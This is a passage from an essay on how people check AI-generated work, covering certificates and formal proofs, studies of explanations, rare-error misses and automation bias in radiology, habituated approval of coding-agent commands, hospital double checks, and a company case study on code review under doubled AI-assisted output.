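The factors are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a simple procedure can confirm. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post on checking AI output, points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if there were a way to identify the other 10%. A certificate makes this possible without the user having to know the error rate or trust the assistant. Even a model that proposed wrong factors 99 times in 100 would be useful, as long as each attempt took little time and compute, because multiplying the factors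 would expose every wrong answer. The check is also independent in the sense defined earlier, since whatever misled the assistant has no effect on the multiplication.

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have certificates of this kind. A program must be able to confirm the certificate in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a program can solve from scratch within the same kind of limit. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same. If they are, every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

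In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher, thinks the original question still needs new methods, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. So for factoring and many other problems, finding an answer is harder than checking one with the best methods we have, but a better method could narrow that gap.

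The definition of NP requires a short, easily checked proof only for "yes" answers. If an assistant proposes a delivery route shorter than 1,000 kilometres, the user can add up the distances. If it reports that no such route exists, there is no known short proof of that in general, and the user may have to repeat the search. Claims that something is absent are also common in ordinary work, and they are a large part of why checking is slow.

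### The Jacobian counterexample

A counterexample can also be a certificate. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, computed from the map's partial derivatives, is non-zero at a point when no two inputs near that point share an output. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two inputs anywhere share an output.

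On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false, in a post whose wording became the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map sends $(x, y, z)$ to the three numbers

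$$(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.$$

To confirm the counterexample, a reader computes the determinant and then evaluates the map at three points. The determinant takes some algebra, but every term containing $x$, $y$ or $z$ cancels and leaves −2. A few lines of code will do it, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* prints some. The three points are

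$$(0, 0, -\tfrac14), \quad (1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2}), \quad (-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2}),$$

and the map sends all of them to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. This part is manageable by hand. At the second point $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and the first coordinate is

$$\left(-\tfrac12\right)^3 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14.$$

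A map that sends three inputs to one output can't have an inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

The mathematician Terence Tao describes checking the counterexample as extremely quick in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the calculation with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open.

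Most of Tao's post explains why the example works, since the formula on its own looks like "a massive miracle". The explanation uses a good deal of geometry, which readers can skip if they only want to know whether the conjecture is false.

### Computer-checked proof

Few theorems come down to a single calculation, but a formal proof can serve as a certificate for the others because it breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Writing such proofs by hand was too tedious for most purposes, but Taylor reports that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers this way.

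The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

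The communities could move so fast because they had only four things to establish, and none of them required reading the proof:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that the theorem matches it.
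- The proof is valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

Using several checkers was a sensible precaution, because Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood the proof when the communities made their statement.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the claim its author intended, so someone has to read the statement and decide. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof. It is harder when an assistant writes both the statement and the proof of a new result.

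OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). It later withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. These withdrawals don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, because nobody has checked the rest systematically.

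Lean code didn't always show that a paper's main theorem was correct either. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never presented the code as proving the manuscript's main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the manuscript came with verified code could have assumed it did.

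Outside mathematics, the statement to be proved can be much harder to get right. *Automation and Validation* reports that the formally verified version of some collision-avoidance software for drones assumed two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The proof was sound, but real aircraft don't fly like that. The post also argues that proving the wrong thing is far more likely than a mistake by the proof checker.

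### When reading takes longer than writing

A mathematical result can take longer to check than to produce if it has neither a short certificate nor a complete formal proof. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) documents such a case involving AdaBoost, a method for training a classifier by combining many weak rules. At each step, AdaBoost picks the rule that does best on the current weighting of the training examples, then gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong. In 2012, Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle.

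Wang, working with GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, found a set of training examples that is a counterexample. Producing it took about two weeks and more than a hundred queries, and verifying it took over a month.

This is a counterexample, like Alpöge's, but a reader can't confirm it by running AdaBoost on the examples, because the weights might still settle into a cycle after the run ends. Wang's proof has to show that they never will. It joins two small learning problems that compete for each update and approach the same pattern at different speeds. The ratio of the logarithms of those speeds is irrational, so the share of updates that each problem gets approaches an irrational number. If the weights were approaching a repeating cycle, that number would be rational.

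A program checks all the finite calculations in exact arithmetic. Someone still had to read the argument from those calculations to the conclusion, and Wang also rewrote much of it for clarity. A full formal proof would have replaced most of the reading, but someone or something would have had to write it.

The month of checking was for the first version. In later conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped cut the number of training examples from $10^{30}$ to 2,500 and halved the number of regions that needed checking. So an assistant can sometimes make its own output easier to check later. Wang stresses that this was a single project with no controlled comparison, so it can't show how often checking an output takes longer than producing it.

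### Partial checks

Most work that people give to an assistant has no certificate and nothing to prove formally. A quick check may still prove an output wrong, though an output that passes may be wrong too. For example, the two factors of RSA-896 end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. This check takes a minute with a pencil and would expose a single wrong digit among the last three of either factor, but it would miss a wrong digit anywhere else. *Automation and Validation* calls such tests consistency checks and gives the example of confirming that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs.

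A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Hundreds of tests can run in minutes while the programmer does something else. When they all pass, the code gives the expected results on those inputs. This is useful to know, but a maintainer deciding whether to merge a change also wants to know whether it fits the design, repeats existing code or will be hard to modify later.

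METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The changes came from models of 2024 and 2025, so the proportion is probably lower for current models. But a test suite would miss the same faults in a newer model's code, because nobody wrote it to detect them. Tests are even weaker evidence when the assistant wrote them, because a misunderstanding of the request can affect both the code and the tests.

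Some checks on legal citations are similarly much quicker than others. One database search can confirm that a case exists, but confirming that it supports the point means reading the judgment, finding the relevant passage, separating the ruling from incidental remarks and making sure that no later court has overturned it. If a search takes one minute and a careful reading takes thirty, a filing with thirty citations takes half an hour to check for invented cases and fifteen hours to check for misused ones. Software can take over the searches, but the citation checker mentioned earlier was weakest at catching misdescriptions of real cases.

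Omissions are even harder to check for, and the difficulty depends largely on the request. If an analyst asks for nine named figures and the brief contains eight, the gap is easy to see. If the analyst asks for the main risks in a company's filing and gets six, only someone who reads the filing can tell whether a seventh was left out. Checking that nothing important is missing can therefore mean doing most of the task again. An analyst can avoid some of this work by listing in advance what the output must cover, but only for things the analyst already knows to ask about.

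### Whether explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that an assistant's explanation makes its answer easier to check only when it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld were trying to account for a series of experiments in which people given AI advice with explanations rarely did better than the person or the AI alone. In most of those tasks, the explanation showed what had influenced the AI's answer but gave people no way to tell whether the answer was right.

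In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often in hard mazes when they also got an explanation, but the explanation made little difference in mazes they could easily solve themselves. A route through a maze is close to a certificate, since anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. The experiment predates today's assistants and used an artificial task, but it supports the idea that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking.

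A medical diagnosis can't be checked by tracing a route. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group shown a single diagnosis.

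Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so part of the gain could have come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this. But when they kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

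When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave its diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the single diagnosis. If reading the reasoning had exposed errors, the first figure should have been clearly lower. Radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time. These comparisons are rough because there were few failures and the formats didn't all fail on the same cases. Radiologists also followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

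The most useful explanation is often a pointer to evidence that the assistant didn't produce. An analyst who is given "page 47, second table, third row" as the source of a revenue figure can check it in seconds. A paragraph on why the figure is plausible takes longer to read, and the analyst would still have to find the page.

### Costs by type of output

The costs below are rough and assume that the person checking knows the field.

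| Output | Check | Cost | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a large number | Multiply them | Under a second | The factors are right | Whether they are prime, which another quick test settles |
| Explicit counterexample, as for the Jacobian conjecture | Calculate the stated properties | Minutes | The conjecture is false | Why the example works |
| Formal proof | Run proof checkers and read the statement | Machine time, plus expert time for an unfamiliar statement | The formal statement is true | Whether it matches the intended claim |
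| Written proof, as for AdaBoost | Read the argument | Days to months | A careful reader found no error | Errors the reader missed |
| Code change | Run the tests | Minutes of machine time | It gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether a maintainer would merge it |
| Figure from a filing | Look it up | Seconds with a page reference, minutes without | The figure is in the filing | Whether it is the right figure for the purpose |
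| Legal citation | Search for the case | About a minute | The case exists | Whether it supports the point |
| Legal citation | Read the case and its later history | Half an hour or more | The case supports the point | Whether a more relevant case is missing |
| Summary or list of risks | Read the whole source | Much of the unaided time | The reader found nothing important missing | Omissions the reader also overlooked |
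| Diagnosis from a scan | Read the scan afresh | Much of the unaided time | A second reader agrees | Whether both made the same mistake |

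## What human checkers miss

The table shows what a check requires when someone does it properly. But even people with the time, skill and clear instructions to do that miss errors, and how many they miss depends partly on what they expect to find.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists describe this kind of task with signal detection theory. A checker flags an output when their suspicion of it passes some threshold. Flagging a wrong output is a *hit*, letting one through is a *miss*, and flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine and some correct outputs look odd. So unless checkers get better evidence, they can only reduce misses by raising more false alarms.

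For example, suppose a checker's suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another for wrong ones, with equal spreads and averages three standard deviations apart. If the checker flags every output above a threshold halfway between the averages, it misses 6.7% of the wrong outputs and flags 6.7% of the correct ones. Raising the threshold by about one standard deviation cuts false alarms to 0.7% but increases misses to 30%, even though the checker can still tell correct outputs from wrong ones as well as before.

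The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $q$ be the error rate, $c$ the cost of a miss, $a$ the cost of a false alarm, and $d$ the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Measured from the average for correct outputs, the best threshold is

$$t^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{(1-q)\,a}{q\,c}.$$

As errors become rarer, the threshold for flagging an output should rise if a miss only lets through a typo. But high stakes can cancel this out. When 1% of outputs are wrong and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is the halfway point, the same as if half the outputs were wrong and both mistakes were equally harmful.

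### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things they rarely find. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) reports a similar effect in experts. Radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when they looked at them in a batch where cancer was common.

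In a study of Swedish screening, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread old mammograms in a set with far more cancers than usual. They caught many more cancers than the original readers had, but they also flagged many more healthy women.

People are also more likely to miss the types of target that appear least often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who often corrects an assistant's transposed digits may still miss the one brief in a thousand that uses the wrong company's filing.

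Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argues that many of the misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. But making people wait before answering doesn't solve the problem, according to the review of earlier work in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. An abstract quoted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reports that when 98% of bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms but didn't answer any faster. That also counts against haste, and it fits the explanation that people need less evidence to report a target when targets are common, and more when they are rare.

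Rarity also seems to affect how people search. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people typically give up sooner and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

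Errors are therefore harder to catch when an assistant makes fewer of them. If Wolfe's figures applied to outputs, an assistant that was wrong half the time would produce 5,000 wrong outputs in 10,000, and the checker would miss 350 of them. One that was wrong 1% of the time would produce 100, and the checker would miss 30. The more accurate assistant is still much safer, but missed errors fall only about twelvefold while total errors fall fiftyfold.

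By these figures, a trial run can also overstate how many errors reviewers will catch in practice. A company's reviewers might catch 93% of errors in a test batch where half the outputs are wrong, but only 70% after it deploys an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time.

### Deferring to the machine

Seeing the machine's answer first gives a checker another reason to miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image appeared next to a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

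| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. They still gave the wrong category to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

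These numbers don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, that its 30% error rate on the last 40 mammograms was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. But the high error rate makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions even though these were common enough to notice.

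Two smaller studies compare readings with and without AI. In one of them, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which had a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each experience level had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against false AI findings, especially given the results for mammograms.

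The other study, which Sánchez reviews, concerns cancers that the AI failed to flag. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that people treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. That would be a serious problem for anyone checking an assistant's work for omissions.

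A larger randomised study of 457 clinicians found a smaller effect. Systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect them (*From model failure to system harm*). Studies may differ partly because some advice is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people defer more when it is harder to confirm an answer for themselves. If so, people are most likely to accept mistakes in the outputs that are hardest to check.

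The name "automation bias" may be too narrow. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Approving by habit

Checkers also get used to saying yes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

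The approval rate alone can't show whether users check commands carefully. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, someone who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who never read anything would approve 100%. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't agree to everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean that they want something different. Similarly, when a reviewer approves a code change without comment, we can't tell whether they checked it carefully.

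Giving up approvals altogether can also be reasonable. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. Some of them have probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

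Testing whether people pay attention to permission requests requires knowing which requests they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

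Habituation could explain the drop, but so could other factors. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and testers who click quickly would reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs, so developers may well be more careful with their own projects. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers missed six out of seven of them, so even much more careful users could miss a lot.

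### Whether a second person helps

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But when they check one after the other, errors are even rarer in the outputs the second checker sees, because the first has already removed most of them. If 1% of outputs start out wrong and the first checker catches 70% of the errors, only about 0.3% of the outputs that reach the second are wrong.

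Hospitals have tested double checks more than most workplaces, with disappointing results. AHRQ PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) describes a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found 13 studies of double-checking medication. Three were of high quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with a double check and 2.98 with a single one. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

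The checks also take a lot of time. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital and timed the double checks at 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If those checks prevented as many errors as in the older comparison, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This figure is only a rough guide, because it combines two quite different studies and the older one may have missed many errors. That much checking could still be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but it would be far too much for a vitamin.

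The required checks in the children's hospital, which didn't significantly reduce errors, were almost never fully independent. The study is therefore good evidence against double checks as nurses usually do them, but very little evidence about independent ones. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* makes a similar point about Koyama's review, arguing that a lack of good studies is no reason to give up independent checks where they are most needed.

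At the children's hospital, medication errors were less likely and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules didn't require, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). People may check better when they have chosen to. But nurses who ask for an extra check may also be more careful in general, so the check itself may not explain the difference.

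Simulations show that a double check can fail even when it is done. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 exercise with eight planted medication hazards, participants typically spotted or avoided six but carried out only one of the seven steps of a proper double check.

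Social pressure explains some of this. Each checker may rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. Interruptions and the lack of a free colleague also hinder checks, so a rule requiring independent checks won't achieve much unless the hospital provides the staff and time for them.

### What improves detection

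One proposal is to have people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. Liu and colleagues recommend a method for supervising trainee doctors, called DEFT-AI, in which the trainee explains a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion. The eye-tracking study gives some indirect support. Readers who worked without prompts found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, so readers who recorded their findings first would have noted most of those cancers before seeing the AI's output. They would then have to stand by their findings when the AI disagreed, which the study didn't test. Committing first also means doing much of the work by hand, and it doesn't help with rarity, since people miss rare targets even without a machine.

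The evidence is better for planting known errors. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and alerts screeners when they spot one. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the share of real targets that the students found, with no significant increase in false alarms. The improvement was about the same whether the added displays came in a single block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered among the real ones, with a T in all of them. In a later eye-tracking experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and planting targets raised detection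 from 68% to 76%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making people think targets are more common. The feedback itself doesn't seem to cause the improvement.

However, people only got better at finding the kind of target the researchers had planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found no more Os than before. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the more frequently planted target and didn't inspect more letters overall, which may explain the result. A manager who plants wrong figures in an assistant's briefs should therefore expect reviewers to catch more wrong figures, but probably not more omissions.

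Studies closer to real work give mixed results. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained airport screeners spotted more weapons during a burst of bags with frequent threats, and that the improvement lasted after threats became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies and only such bursts worked, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better in a breast-screening task than having two people screen.

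Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how many errors a checker misses, which nobody knows in ordinary work. If a checker catches 86 of 100 planted errors, the miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between 8% and 22%. The miss rate in ordinary work may be higher, because planting makes errors more common and therefore easier to catch. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and, before the output goes out, remove any that the checker missed.

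Changing the question might help too. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the rare-target effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The effect returned in another experiment when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A reviewer could similarly pick the least convincing figure in a brief and look it up. Looking it up would replace that second judgment with evidence, so this might work better for briefs than it did in the laboratory, but that would need testing.

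Limiting how much people check has the weakest direct support of these remedies. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, but even then they rejected only about one dangerous command in six. If their results are typical, shorter sessions would prevent some of the decline, but people would still miss most dangerous commands. Removing routine requests could do more, because it would make the dangerous ones a larger share of what people see.

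## Evidence from code review

Software teams routinely check each other's work and record each check, so code review provides unusually good evidence about what happens when assistants produce work faster than people can read it.

### What a review involves

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually works on a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, a proposed change submitted for review. Colleagues see which lines the change adds and removes, along with a description of its purpose. A reviewer reads it, asks questions or requests corrections, and eventually approves it, and someone then merges it into the program. The reviewer must understand the change, judge whether it is correct and secure, and consider its long-term effects, according to *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects.

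He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that code review spreads knowledge of the code as well as finding defects. Teammates who have read each other's changes can still repair a payment system after the person who wrote it leaves. Tests and AI reviewers can take over some of the search for defects, but people learn the code only by spending time on it.

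Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Even then, much of the reviewing was light. Before AI wrote most of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied, only about 39% of pull requests received a written comment from a human reviewer. Osmani reports that 16% of pull requests at Anthropic received a substantive review before the company introduced an AI reviewer. These figures don't measure how many defects the reviewers caught, but they suggest that a second person rarely read human-written code closely, line by line.

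### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

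Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this stricter estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level.

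The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it. It could have come from better models and AI reviewers, or from any other company-wide change. He and colleagues therefore place the effect of AI between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The effect is less certain than that range suggests because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give an average gain of 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level.

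The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more and longer pull requests to read.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
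| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

By these figures, people kept doing careful reviews. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two thirds, about as much as the number of reviewers did. But the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled.

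Reviewers couldn't keep up simply by reading faster. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and about 12,500 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would have needed roughly 13 hours a month to read one colleague's work in early 2025 and 31 hours in April 2026, or about a fifth of a full-time job. Some of those lines were probably deletions or generated files, which need less attention, but reviewers may need more time when they have to trace how a change affects the rest of the system.

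Careful review also became slower. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more of them bypassed the queue for human review. Late in the study, the company began allowing some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

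### What flat reverts can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is decent evidence for that limited claim, since the company would probably have had to undo more of its new code if lighter review had let many more serious defects through.

However, if the share of pull requests that are reverted stays the same while the total grows, the number of reverts grows too. In He and colleagues' model, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. The company also had about 50% more active developers, so total reverts roughly doubled. Customers notice how often the software fails, and a lower failure rate per pull request does little for them if there are three times as many pull requests.

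Programmers also repair many defects without undoing the change that caused them. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests in general, but the company's records don't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. To see whether AI-written code was linked to new faults, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging a change labelled as AI-written. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that the developers were busier rather than that the code was worse, though the test would miss any fault that a colleague fixed.

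Other kinds of damage take longer to appear. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and duplicated code causes trouble only when someone has to change every copy. A team that no longer understands its system may not notice until something unusual breaks.

Even if the true rate of defects stayed the same, there could be several explanations. The AI-written code may have contained fewer defects, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts. To distinguish between these, the company would have had to choose at random which pull requests a person reviewed.

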